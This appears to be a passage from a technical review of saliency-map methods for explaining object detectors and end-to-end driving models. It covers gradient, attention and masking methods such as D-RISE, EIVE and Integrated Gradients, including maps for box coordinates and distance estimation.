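$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A} = p_c\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A} - \sum_j p_j\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial A}\Big)$$

Suppose a detector classifies a person in the image with probabilities of 0.6 for pedestrian, 0.3 for cyclist and 0.1 for background. The cell covering the upper body has a gradient of 1 for both the pedestrian and the cyclist score. The cell covering the feet on the road has a gradient of 0.5 for the pedestrian score only. All other gradients are zero, and both activations are 1.

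If the target output is the raw pedestrian score, the upper body gets 1 and the feet get 0.5. If it is the probability, the upper body gets 0.6 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.06 and the feet get 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.12, so the order reverses. The raw score's map shows what supports "pedestrian", which is probably what an engineer investigating a missed detection wants. The probability's map shows what separates a pedestrian from the alternatives, so it is probably the better choice for investigating a confusion between pedestrians and cyclists.

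### One-stage detectors

Suppose RetinaNet detects a pedestrian from one cell of its finest pyramid level, where cells are 8 pixels apart. A head with five 3-by-3 convolutional layers computes the class score. The gradient of that score covers 3 by 3 cells at the input of the last layer, and each earlier layer adds one cell on every side. At the output of the pyramid, it covers at most 11 by 11 cells, or 88 by 88 pixels.

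The gradient is zero everywhere outside this window and at the outputs of the other pyramid levels, so a blank map may simply mean that the engineer picked the wrong level. Crossing stripes 60 pixels from the cell can't appear on the map at this layer, even if they influenced the score through the backbone. To look for them, the engineer has to compute the map at a layer inside the backbone, where the gradient has spread further. Maps from earlier layers are harder to read, though, because those layers respond to simpler patterns. Zhao and Chan use the pyramid's feature maps for every detector that has a pyramid, which gives clean maps but hides distant context.

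Several versions of YOLO add a complication, because their confidence is a product of two probabilities. Objectness, $o$, is the probability that a box contains any object, and $p$ is the probability of the class if it does. If $a$ and $b$ are the raw scores behind $o$ and $p$, the gradient of the confidence is

$$\frac{\partial (op)}{\partial A} = op\Big[(1-o)\frac{\partial a}{\partial A} + (1-p)\frac{\partial b}{\partial A}\Big]$$

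The less certain factor dominates the map. With $o = 0.98$ and $p = 0.6$, the weights in the brackets are 0.02 for objectness and 0.4 for the class. If the stripes helped to raise the objectness score, they would hardly show in the map. With $o = 0.5$ and $p = 0.95$, perhaps in the same scene at dusk, the weights are 0.5 and 0.05, and the map would mostly explain objectness. The two maps could look very different even if the detector used the image in the same way both times.

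Separate maps for $a$ and $b$ are safer. The same issue arises in FCOS, which multiplies the class probability by an estimate of how close the cell is to the object's centre. Newer versions of YOLO such as YOLOv8 have no separate objectness score, so their raw class score is enough.

### Two-stage detectors

In Faster R-CNN, the natural target output is the raw class score that the second stage gives a proposal. Its gradient passes back through a few layers to a small grid, typically 7 by 7 cells, which region-of-interest pooling extracted from the feature maps for that proposal. RoIAlign, a common version of this pooling, samples the feature map at points inside the proposal and computes each value as a weighted average of the four nearest feature-map cells.

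The backward pass uses the same weights to distribute each sample point's gradient among the cells it read. If a sample point lies a quarter of the way from one cell's centre to the next along a row, a gradient of 0.8 is split into 0.6 for the nearer cell and 0.2 for the farther one. Cells that no sample point reads receive no gradient, so the gradient at this feature map is zero outside the proposal, apart from a margin of up to one cell. Inside the proposal, uneven sampling can leave a checkerboard pattern.

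A map that stops at the edge of the pedestrian therefore doesn't show that the detector ignored the surroundings, because it would stop there even if the detector had used them. The map is cut off at the edge of the proposal rather than the final box, which the second stage has shifted. As with RetinaNet, a map from a layer inside the backbone can include context from outside the region.

The map also omits how the first stage produced the region. Training code for two-stage detectors commonly detaches the proposals, which means it treats them as constants when it computes gradients for the second stage. A backward pass from the class score still reaches the shared backbone through the features inside the region, but it doesn't enter the layers that predict the region's coordinates. An engineer can check this by testing whether the proposal coordinates carry a gradient. Removing the detachment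 doesn't change the detections, but it lets gradients reach those layers only if the pooling step also computes gradients for the coordinates.

This omission matters for the engineer at the crossing. When Zlotnikov and colleagues swapped backgrounds, context mainly affected whether a candidate box appeared, and a map of the second-stage score would miss most of that effect. The engineer can remedy this by computing a second map, with the region proposal network's score for the surviving proposal as the target output. If the stripes are bright on this map and dark on the other, that would suggest they helped the detector find the person but not classify the person.

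### Object queries and cross-attention

Transformer detectors such as DETR start from a fixed set of object queries, which are vectors learned in training, rather than from proposals or cells with reference boxes. Each query passes through a stack of decoder layers, usually six, and becomes either one detection or "no object". Training matches every labelled object to a single query, so these detectors generally need no NMS. The engineer selects the query that produced a detection and differentiates its raw class score.

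The queries collect information from the image through cross-attention. Every location $n$ of the encoded image has a key $k_n$ and a value $v_n$, both vectors. A query $q_i$ compares itself with all the keys and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$a_{in} = \mathrm{softmax}_n\Big(\frac{q_i \cdot k_n}{\sqrt{d}}\Big), \qquad h_i = \sum_n a_{in} v_n$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. The attention weights $a_{in}$ are never negative and add up to 1. Gradients flow back through both the values and the weights. In DETR, an encoder has already mixed information from all locations, so the gradient of one query's score can reach the whole image. DETR has no feature pyramid, and Zhao and Chan compute its saliency maps at the last stage of the backbone. In Deformable DETR, each query samples only a few points at each scale, so the gradient at the layer it samples from is zero elsewhere,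 as with region-of-interest pooling.

*EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) skips the backward pass and uses the attention weights as the map, since they already form an image-sized grid for each query. For a given object, it scores each query in the last decoder layer by multiplying the query's probability for the object's class by the IoU of its box with the object's box. It then combines the highest-scoring query's attention weights from all six layers, counting more heavily the layers in which the query already fitted the object well.

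EIVE then combines the layers by taking the square root of the product of their weighted arithmetic mean and weighted geometric mean, which removes locations that only one layer used. For example, if two layers have equal weight, a location with attention of 0.4 in both keeps 0.4, because both means are 0.4. A location with 0.8 in one layer and 0 in the other has the same arithmetic mean but a geometric mean of 0, so it ends up at practically 0.

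Xiang and colleagues compared EIVE with gradient and masking methods on five transformer detectors. The table gives their results for Deformable DETR on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The insertion and deletion scores are for the object's class.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Saliency inside the object's box | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
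| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | 0.212 | 1.1% | 0.53 |
| ODAM | 0.139 | 0.153 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| D-RISE | 0.171 | 0.142 | 1.1% | 16.0 |
| EIVE | 0.235 | 0.156 | 85.9% | 0.37 |

EIVE is clearly best on insertion and slightly worse than ODAM and D-RISE on deletion. Xiang and colleagues suggest, based on similar results on another dataset, that masking methods mark broader regions, including context, so deleting those regions removes more evidence. If so, EIVE's compact maps leave out context that the detector used, and the 85.9% inside the box is partly a weakness. The comparison also covers only correct detections with confidence and IoU above 0.5, so it doesn't show how well EIVE explains errors.

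The speed advantage is uncertain too. Xiang and colleagues measured 0.17 to 0.54 seconds for an ODAM map, whereas Zhao and Chan report about 2 milliseconds. The two teams used different detectors and may not have timed the same steps.

In one error analysis, Xiang and colleagues skipped the fusion and looked only at the last layer. When DETR labelled a person in bed as "bed", the query's attention had spread to the quilt and pillows, while for correct labels it stayed mainly on the body. An engineer would want to see this attention to context, which the full fusion might have dimmed.

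They also trained detectors to keep their attention near the labelled boxes. For Deformable DETR on COCO at one image size, the share of saliency inside the box rose from 79% to 94%, and mean average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors, rose from 0.382 to 0.396. As with Odam-Train, having more of the saliency inside the box doesn't prove that the detector stopped using context.

### Whether attention weights explain a detection

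Researchers disagree about whether attention weights can serve as explanations. Those in favour argue that the weights are part of the detector's computation on the image, whereas a gradient describes only what would happen after a small change. If a location has a weight of zero, it contributes nothing to the query in that layer.

The argument against using attention maps as explanations is that an attention weight measures how much of a location's value goes into the query, not how that value affects the score. Suppose a query's attention weights are 0.7 for the pedestrian, 0.2 for the crossing stripes and 0.1 for the empty road. Per unit of weight, the pedestrian's value adds 0.5 to the class score, the stripes' value adds 4 and the road's adds nothing. The pedestrian then contributes 0.35 and the stripes 0.8. The attention map would be brightest on the pedestrian, although most of the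 score came from the stripes. Multiplying each weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight gives the correct contributions in this example.

Raw attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Each query also has only one set of weights, so the map is the same whether the engineer wants to explain the pedestrian score, the cyclist score or the position of the box.

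Xiang and colleagues note that displaying attention alone often fails to reflect the basis of a decision, and they cite this as a reason for combining layers. But combining layers still doesn't show how the value vectors affected the decision. Attention maps do reasonably well in tests that average over many objects, so they are useful for a quick look. Such averages can hide the dependence that worries the engineer at the crossing, who should therefore check a clean attention map against one that uses gradients.

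### Detectors that use several cameras

A vehicle with cameras on all sides often has a single detector that locates objects around it in three dimensions. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein, 2023) studies SpatialDETR, in which each object query attends to the images from six cameras at once. Each detection is therefore explained by six maps. The software should rescale them together, because rescaling each one separately would make a camera with almost no influence look as important as the others. For objects seen by two cameras, Beemelmanns and colleagues also calculated each camera's share of the attention, which could help an investigator who suspects that one lens was dirty.

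One study compared raw attention with gradient methods on nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings, by masking the most salient pixels and measuring how far the detector's overall score fell. The two best methods were one that takes the highest attention weight across all layers and a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies the attention weights by their gradients. Attention from the last layer alone did worse. These results don't fully support the abstract's claim that the raw-attention method outperforms the others, though it does need less memory and time than the gradient methods. The test masked regions for all detections together, so it doesn't show whether the map for any one pedestrian is right.

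The study also gives a reason to doubt EIVE's fusion. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that each decoder layer concentrated on a different part of a pedestrian, with a preference for the lower torso and legs. Taking the maximum across layers keeps a part that only one layer used, while EIVE's geometric mean suppresses it. If only one layer uses the crossing stripes, EIVE would tend to remove them from the map.

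Some multi-camera detectors, such as BEVFormer, first convert the images into a bird's-eye grid of the surroundings. A saliency map computed at that grid highlights places on the road. To find out which pixels mattered, the engineer has to continue the backward pass to the camera images.

### Detectors built to be interpretable

Another approach is to design the detector so that part of its calculation can serve as the map. Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *PIEDet*, modified a one-stage detector in this way. At each pyramid level, PIEDet learns one prototype per class, a vector that represents the typical features of that class. The raw class score of a cell is the dot product of its feature vector $z_{ij}$ with the normalised prototype $\hat{p}_k$, plus a constant for the class:

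$$S_{k,ij} = \sigma\big(\langle z_{ij}, \hat{p}_k\rangle + b_k\big)$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. PIEDet makes the map for a class without a backward pass. It enlarges these probabilities to the size of the image, averages them over the pyramid levels and rescales them.

On ExDark, a set of low-light photographs, PIEDet reached a mean average precision of 69.1% at an IoU of 0.5, against 64.4% for YOLOv8, and ran slightly faster. Its maps were not consistently more faithful than gradient maps. On ExDark, the gradient method ODAM did better on both insertion (0.191 against 0.162) and deletion (0.357 against 0.379, where lower is better). On photographs taken in haze, PIEDet did better on insertion and ODAM on deletion.

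PIEDet's map shows exactly how well each cell matched the prototype, but not why the cell had those features. If stripes affected the pedestrian's feature vector through the backbone, the map doesn't show it. Averaging the levels also mixes in scores that played no part in a given detection. Training pushes high responses into the labelled boxes. The map is also specific to a class rather than a single detection, so an accident investigator would still need a gradient or masking method to explain why the detector found one particular person.

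### Driving models without a separate detector

An end-to-end driving model turns camera images into a planned trajectory, so there may be no pedestrian score to explain, and the engineer has to derive a target output from the trajectory. *TuringPAI* (2026), a report by the carmaker XPeng, describes a model that takes four frames from each of seven cameras and predicts 72 points along the vehicle's path over the next six seconds. Its attribution analysis, which traces the output back to the input, is only a visual comparison between two versions of the model.

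Planned speed and sideways position after two seconds are both possible targets, and they can produce different maps. A pedestrian who makes the car brake without steering should appear mainly on the speed map. The distance between the new trajectory and the original one doesn't work as a target for gradients. This distance is at its minimum, zero, for the unaltered image, so the gradient of the squared distance is zero at every pixel.

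The architecture can also block the gradient, as detached proposals do. The planner in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) proposes several trajectories, scores each one and picks the best. The part that computes the scores receives a detached copy of the planner's internal summary of the scene. A backward pass from a score therefore can't reach the image through that copy, and the saliency map would omit any influence the scene had by that route. An engineer can remove the detachment when computing the map without changing the chosen trajectory.

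An image map also leaves out inputs that aren't images. This planner receives the vehicle's recent motion as well as the camera image, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* cites earlier work in which planners using only such motion data scored highly on tests with recorded drives. Even if speed determined most of the plan, the image map would still have a bright spot somewhere because it is rescaled. The engineer should compare the gradients for both kinds of input before interpreting the image map.

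In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) mask the images instead of using gradients, which lets them use the distance between trajectories. They divide the six camera images into small regions and search for those that nearly reproduce the original trajectory when only they are kept, and that change it most when they are removed. To save time, the search ranks groups of neighbouring regions first, then the regions within each group.

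They then tested whether the maps could be used to predict bad plans. For three planners, they measured how concentrated each map was over all the pixels, within each camera image and across the cameras, and used these three measures to predict whether the planned path would cross an obstacle. On scenes not used for fitting, the predictions reached an average AUROC of about 0.77. AUROC is the chance that a plan with a collision gets a higher risk score than one without, and guessing gives 0.5. Predictions from the number and layout of objects in the scene reached only 0.55 to 0.61.

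More concentrated maps were associated with higher collision risk, which fits the idea that a plan based on little evidence is fragile. But the collisions were overlaps between planned paths and labelled objects in recordings, so nobody has yet tested map concentration as a warning sign on a moving vehicle. The main obstacle is speed, since one map took between 174 seconds and 21 minutes to compute, depending on the planner. Yang and colleagues suggest that gradient-based methods could make real-time use possible.

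*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, it reports how strongly the feature is active and how much it raised or lowered the score of the selected trajectory. A feature for a car ahead can be active in a scene and still lower the score of the trajectory the model chose. A saliency map of the trajectory alone would show where the influence came from, but wouldn't identify the feature.

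## Explaining box coordinates with pixel-level gradients

A detector can correctly report a pedestrian and still draw the box in the wrong place. The lower edge matters most to a vehicle that estimates distance from its camera, because it marks where the feet meet the road. On flat ground, with a level camera, the distance is

$$Z = \frac{f\,h}{d}$$

Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $h$ is the camera's height, and $d$ is the number of pixel rows between the horizon and the lower edge of the box. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres above the road, an edge 75 rows below the horizon is 20 metres away. If the box's lower edge is 30 rows too high, the estimate becomes 33 metres. Small errors matter more at long range, since an error of one row changes the estimate by about 0.3 metres at a distance of 20 metres and 2.5 metres at 60.

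The usual accuracy tests can miss this error. A person 1.7 metres tall covers 85 rows at 20 metres, and the shortened box covers 55 of them. Its IoU with the correct box is 0.65, so a test with a threshold of 0.5 counts the detection as correct. A map for the class score doesn't help either, since the class is right. The engineer needs a map whose target output is the lower edge, usually written $y_{\max}$ because image rows are numbered from the top.

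### Gradients at the pixels

The simplest such map is the plain pixel gradient, $M = \partial Y/\partial x$. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, looked into why these maps are so noisy. They changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see and followed the gradient at one pixel along the way. The classifier's answer stayed the same, but the gradient fluctuated strongly. They therefore average the maps of $n$ copies of the image, each with different random noise added:

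$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps for the classifier tested, and using more than 50 noisy copies brought little further improvement. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the added noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range, for example by making a white stripe brighter than the maximum pixel value, and that these impossible images add noise to the map.

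Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass instead. Ordinary backpropagation stops the signal at every ReLU whose input was negative. Guided Backpropagation also stops every negative signal:

$$R^l = [f^l > 0]\,[R^{l+1} > 0]\,R^{l+1}$$

$f^l$ is the value entering the ReLU, $R^{l+1}$ is the signal arriving from the output side, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If two channels send signals of 3 and −2 back to the same pixel, the gradient is 1, but Guided Backpropagation gives 3 because it discards the negative signal. Its maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues found that the method often failed on images with uniform backgrounds. For a coordinate, the negative signals matter as much as the positive ones because they show what moves the edge up. An engineer can look for them by computing a second map with $-y_{\max}$ as the target output.

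Integrated Gradients deals with another weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. It rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although raising $x$ from 0 to 2 produced the whole output. Their method averages the gradients at $m$ steps between a baseline image $x'$ and the real image:

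$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial Y\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With enough steps, the contributions of all pixels add up to $Y(x) - Y(x')$. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image.

A box coordinate has no such neutral value. Given a black image, the detector still calculates a box for the same candidate, perhaps with its lower edge at row 540. If it places the edge at row 555 in the real image, the contributions add up to 15 rows and explain only that difference. With a grey baseline, the edge might start at row 530, and the map could be different.

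A black baseline also hides dark objects, because a pixel that equals the baseline gets a contribution of 0. At night this could remove a pedestrian's black trousers and shoes from the map. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients. An engineer could check the accumulated gradients alone to see whether the shoes are missing only because of their colour.

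### Fine and coarse maps of distant pedestrians

At 60 metres the same pedestrian is 28 pixels tall. A Grad-CAM map from a layer with 32-pixel cells can't separate the feet from the head, because the whole person is shorter than one cell. A pixel-level map has 28 rows for the person, but a few stray bright pixels can easily dominate such a small area.

*Explaining Bounding Boxes in Deep Object Detectors Using Post Hoc Methods* (Nogueira, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of map on KITTI, a collection of driving images. The average object there covers about 9,100 pixels, a quarter of the average in Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. The brightest point lay inside the object's box for 76% of the Guided Backpropagation maps and at most 44% of the Grad-CAM maps. The researchers still found the scattered dots of Guided Backpropagation hard to interpret and preferred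 the maps from the masking method D-RISE, which scored 75%.

Nogueira and colleagues reduced each box to a single number, either the length of its diagonal or the diagonal's slope, which limits what their gradient maps can explain. Neither number changes when the whole box shifts, so the maps cannot explain why a box of the right size sits ten rows too high.

### One map for each edge

*DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) presents a software toolkit that makes five maps per detection: one for the raw class score and one for each box coordinate ($x_{\min}$, $y_{\min}$, $x_{\max}$ and $y_{\max}$). The toolkit converts the detector's offsets from a reference box to positions in the image, then computes the gradients. The researchers applied Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, to two one-stage detectors, SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0, and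 to Faster R-CNN.

For EfficientDet, some coordinate maps were brightest near the edge they explained. The Faster R-CNN maps had a sharp checkerboard pattern. In deletion and insertion tests, Padmanabhan and colleagues tracked both the class probability and the box's IoU with the original box. Smoothed Guided Backpropagation ranked first for SSD512, smoothed Integrated Gradients for EfficientDet and unsmoothed Guided Backpropagation for Faster R-CNN. Unsmoothed Integrated Gradients came last for all three. No method was clearly best for both the class and the box. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* also found, in randomisation tests, that results depended more on the detector than on the method.

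An example from Padmanabhan and colleagues shows how a coordinate map can help with a badly placed box. EfficientDet drew a box around a cat but cut off its tail, giving an IoU of 0.69 with the correct box. The map for $y_{\max}$ was bright at the end of the tail, so the detector had responded to the tail even though the box left it out. They blame features of a nearby monitor for the error, but the bright tail doesn't establish that. To test it, an engineer would have to cover the monitor and see whether the edge moved.

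Gwon and Howell also make five maps per detection with ODSmoothGrad. To test the coordinate maps, they divided the labelled outline of each object into thirds and measured how much of a map's bright area fell in the third nearest the box edge being explained and how much fell in the middle third. They report substantial overlap with the nearest third. Some maps scored low, which they attribute partly to imperfect outlines and partly to features outside the object.

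The test assumes that the evidence for an edge lies close to that edge. This assumption is reasonable for a fully visible object, but it means the test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Gwon and Howell also tested only detections with scores above 0.9, which leaves out many of the cases an engineer would want to investigate.

Two details of ODSmoothGrad matter more for coordinates than for class scores:

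- **Matching between noisy copies.** The IoU threshold of 0.7 allows large differences in the lower edge. An 85-row box and a 60-row box with the same upper edge have an IoU of 0.71, but in the example above they put the pedestrian at 20 and 30 metres. The average would mix explanations of two different distances.
- **Loss of the sign.** As Gwon and Howell describe the calculation, it takes the absolute value of each gradient before averaging. Gradients of 0.6 and −0.4 then average 0.5 instead of 0.1, so opposite fluctuations don't cancel, and the map can't show which way a pixel moves the edge.

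### Showing several detections in one picture

Explaining the detections of ten pedestrians at a crossing takes 50 maps, five for each pedestrian. The DExT toolkit can combine one kind of map, such as the class maps, from all detections into a single picture. It reduces each map to a simple shape and draws that shape in the colour of the detection's box. The shape can be an ellipse fitted to the spread of the salient pixels, contour lines, clusters of salient pixels, or convex polygons around those clusters.

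Padmanabhan and colleagues asked 52 people to choose the most understandable of four versions for three images each. The polygons received 89 of the 156 votes. In 18 cases people rejected all four versions, mostly when the image had more than nine detections or more than three overlapping ones, which is common at busy crossings.

The polygons also don't show which pixels inside them mattered most, and a polygon around the pedestrian's feet and a nearby stripe includes the road between them. The picture helps the engineer choose which detection to examine, but the engineer should then return to the full maps.

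### A pedestrian behind a parked car

Suppose the pedestrian at 20 metres stands behind a parked car. The horizon is at row 500 and the feet would be at row 575, but the bonnet hides everything below row 545. The correct map for $y_{\max}$ depends on how people labelled the training images.

If the labels cover only the visible part of a person, the correct lower edge is row 545, and the map should be bright where the trousers disappear behind the bonnet. The distance formula then gives 33 metres, which is too far even though the box is correct, so the software that estimates distance has to account for the hidden feet.

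If the labels cover the whole body, as in CrowdHuman, the correct lower edge is at row 575, and the detector has to infer it because no pixel shows the feet. The size of the head and shoulders is a good clue to the person's full height, and the car's tyres show where the road is. A faithful map therefore can't mark the feet, and it could be bright far from the lower edge and partly on the car.

Now suppose a detector trained on whole-body labels puts the edge at row 555, which gives a distance of 27 metres. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline that gives row 540, might divide the 15-row difference like this:

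| Region | Contribution to $y_{\max}$ in rows | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Head, shoulders and trunk | +25 | down |
| Border between trousers and bonnet | −12 | up |
| Tyres and road | +2 | down |

The border is the most likely cause, since it seems to have moved the box edge up as if the person ended there. A map that keeps only positive values would leave out this region.

The sign of a plain pixel gradient is harder to interpret. A positive gradient for $y_{\max}$ means that brightening the pixel moves the box's bottom edge down. Dark shoes on pale asphalt could have a negative gradient even though they extend the box, because brightening them would make them blend into the road.

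The sign of the gradient also means different things for different edges. A larger $y_{\max}$ makes the box taller, but a larger $y_{\min}$ moves the upper edge down and makes the box shorter. FCOS avoids this by predicting the distance from a point to each of the four sides, so a positive gradient always means a larger box. Zhao and Chan use this convention in their coordinate maps for FCOS.

### Comparing and combining the maps

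Detectors describe boxes in different ways. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) lists the two usual forms, two opposite corners or a centre with a width and height. Many detectors predict the second form relative to a reference box with centre $y_a$ and height $h_a$. The lower edge is then

$$y_{\max} = y_a + h_a t_y + \tfrac{1}{2} h_a e^{t_h}$$

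where $t_y$ shifts the centre and $t_h$ changes the height. Suppose $h_a$ is 80 rows, $t_h$ is 0, and brightening a pixel raises $t_h$ by 0.01 and lowers $t_y$ by 0.005. The box grows by 0.8 rows while its centre moves up by 0.4, so the upper edge moves and the lower edge stays where it was. A map for $t_h$ marks this pixel, while a map for $y_{\max}$ leaves it blank.

Converting every box to corner positions, as DExT does, removes this mismatch but doesn't make the maps fully comparable. SSD's reference boxes are fixed in advance, but Faster R-CNN's are proposals from the first stage, and the gradient usually doesn't pass through their coordinates. If the first stage already ended the box at the bonnet, the map for $y_{\max}$ explains only the second stage's small correction and misses the cause of the error.

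Researchers also have no agreed way to combine the class map with the four coordinate maps. Zhao and Chan, like Xia and colleagues, take the highest value at each location. If the maps are first rescaled to the same range, faint evidence for one coordinate counts as much as strong evidence for the class. Without rescaling, the result depends on the units, because a class score and a pixel position have no common scale.

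Padmanabhan and colleagues found that for EfficientDet with Guided Backpropagation, the merged map was more faithful to the class decision than the class map was, but the smoothed version of the method reversed this result. A merged map also can't show which output a region affected. If the border at the bonnet is bright, it may have influenced the class, the width of the box or its lower edge, and only the lower edge affects the estimated distance.

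## Masking the image as a slower check on gradient maps

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the image, but an engineer may want to know whether the detector would still find a pedestrian at a crossing if the stripes weren't there. The engineer can test this directly by covering the stripes in the image and running the detector again. Masking methods do this for many parts of the image and turn the changes in the output into a saliency map. They need only the detector's inputs and outputs, so an assessor can use them on a supplier's detector without seeing its weights. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced D-RISE, the standard masking method.

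### How D-RISE builds a map

D-RISE explains a target, which consists of a box and a class, in four steps:

1. It makes a random mask. Each cell of a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16, is visible or hidden with equal probability. The software enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, which blurs the cell edges, and crops it at a random offset.
2. It multiplies the image by the mask and runs the detector on the result, keeping the candidate boxes from before thresholding and NMS.
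3. It compares every candidate with the target and takes the highest similarity as the mask's weight.
4. After 5,000 masks, it multiplies each mask by its weight and adds them all up.

The similarity between the target $t$ and a candidate $j$ is a product of three factors:

$$s(t,j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|}\cdot O_j$$

$L$ is the box, $P$ is the list of class probabilities, and $O_j$ is the candidate's objectness score, which is omitted for detectors that don't compute one. The middle factor is the cosine similarity between the two lists of class probabilities, which is 1 when they have the same proportions. A low value for any factor makes the product low.

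Suppose the target is the pedestrian at the crossing, with a class probability of 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for the rest. One mask hides the pedestrian's legs. The best remaining box has an IoU of 0.75 with the target, an objectness of 0.5, and probabilities of 0.4 for pedestrian and 0.3 for cyclist. The cosine is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, so the similarity is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.30. A box around someone else has an IoU of 0.2, a cosine of 1 and an objectness of 0.9, which gives a similarity of 0.18. The mask's weight is the larger similarity, 0.30, and every pixel the mask left visible receives that weight.

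The sum needs careful reading, because regions that have no effect don't end up at zero. Divide an image into the pedestrian's body, the stripes and some empty road, and let the weight be 0.8 when body and stripes are both visible, 0.6 for the body alone, 0.1 for the stripes alone and 0 for neither. Using each of the eight possible masks once gives these totals:

| Region | Sum of weights when visible | Difference from empty road |
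|---|---|---|
| Body | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Stripes | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Empty road | 1.5 | 0 |

With random masks, the total for empty road also varies by chance. By ordinary sampling statistics, this variation is at least 1.4% with 5,000 masks and at least 3.2% with 1,000. It appears on the map as speckles, which could easily hide the small contribution of a distant pedestrian's shoes.

Masking catches some evidence that gradients miss. In the earlier example, the score was the smaller of a head activation and a leg activation, and the gradient for the head was zero. Hiding either the head or the leg lowers the score, so D-RISE marks both.

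Petsiuk and colleagues also tested D-RISE on a shortcut they had planted. They trained YOLOv3 on images with a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's box. When they moved the dot and the model detected a hydrant on bare background, D-RISE's map highlighted the dot. The evidence is limited to individual examples, but the engineer fears this kind of error with the stripes.

The 16-by-16 grid is coarse for small pedestrians. In an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, each cell measures 80 by 45 pixels, so a person 28 pixels tall fits inside one cell along with the surrounding road. A finer grid needs more masks to give an equally clean map.

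The other weakness appears when a detector has only one class. On CrowdHuman, where every object is a person, Zhao and Chan found that viewers picked out the right person from 60.7% of D-RISE maps, compared with 94.0% for ODAM. They attribute this to the class probabilities, which carry little information in such a dataset. With a single probability, the cosine in the formula is always 1, so without an objectness score, a well-placed box with a confidence of 0.01 counts as much as one with 0.9. For a pedestrian-only detector, the engineer should replace the cosine with the class score.

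### What the published times cover

Petsiuk and colleagues ran D-RISE with 5,000 masks on an Nvidia V100 graphics card, which took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN. These times cover all detections in the image, because the software can compare the same 5,000 outputs with every target. At 70 seconds per frame, an hour of video at 10 frames per second would take 29 days on one card.

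Zhao and Chan give about 2 milliseconds for an ODAM map of one detection and about 3 minutes for D-RISE with FCOS on a whole image. By these figures, ODAM would be about 90,000 times faster for an image with one detection and 4,500 times faster for an image with 20. The 2 milliseconds probably leave out the detector's own run on the image. If each ODAM map takes half a second, close to the slowest time that Xiang and colleagues measured, ODAM would be about 18 times faster for 20 detections.

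Masking takes longer but doesn't always score better. In Nogueira and colleagues' comparison on driving images, D-RISE and Guided Backpropagation placed the brightest point inside the object's box about equally often. This score doesn't show which method better reflects what the detector used. If the detector had relied on the crossing stripes outside the box, a map that was correctly brightest there would have counted as a miss.

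An engineer who suspects that the detector relies on the stripes can cover only those, which takes one extra run of the detector instead of thousands. The covered patch may look unlike anything in the training images, so covering an equal area of plain road in a separate run provides a control. If covering the stripes lowers the pedestrian's score much more than covering the road does, the detector was probably using the stripes, whatever the gradient map shows.

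### Carrying a map from one frame to the next

IncX, the tool presented in *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly, 2024), saves time by running D-RISE only on the first frame of a video. In later frames, it uses a tracker to match each box with the same object's previous box, then shifts and stretches the old saliency map to fit the new box.

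IncX also looks for a small set of pixels that is sufficient for the detection. It hides every pixel below a saliency threshold, checks whether the detector still finds the object, and adjusts the threshold by binary search. This partly tests the result against the current frame, since the detector does find the object from those pixels alone. But it doesn't show that the detector ignored the other pixels when it had the whole image.

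The researchers tested three detectors on short excerpts from four driving datasets. The carried-over maps correlated closely with fresh D-RISE maps, with average coefficients from 0.82 to 0.96. The sufficient pixel sets agreed less well, with an average overlap, measured like IoU, from 0.33 to 0.71.

Only one of the twelve combinations of detector and dataset reached the hundredfold speed-up claimed in the abstract. Faster R-CNN on BDD100K took 1.06 seconds, against 170.55 for D-RISE. The smallest speed-up was about sixfold. If these are times per frame, as seems likely from the D-RISE figures, even the fastest is far too slow for a camera that records 10 frames per second. The D-RISE maps used only 1,000 masks with a grid of 4 by 4 cells, so the comparison provides little evidence about fine detail.

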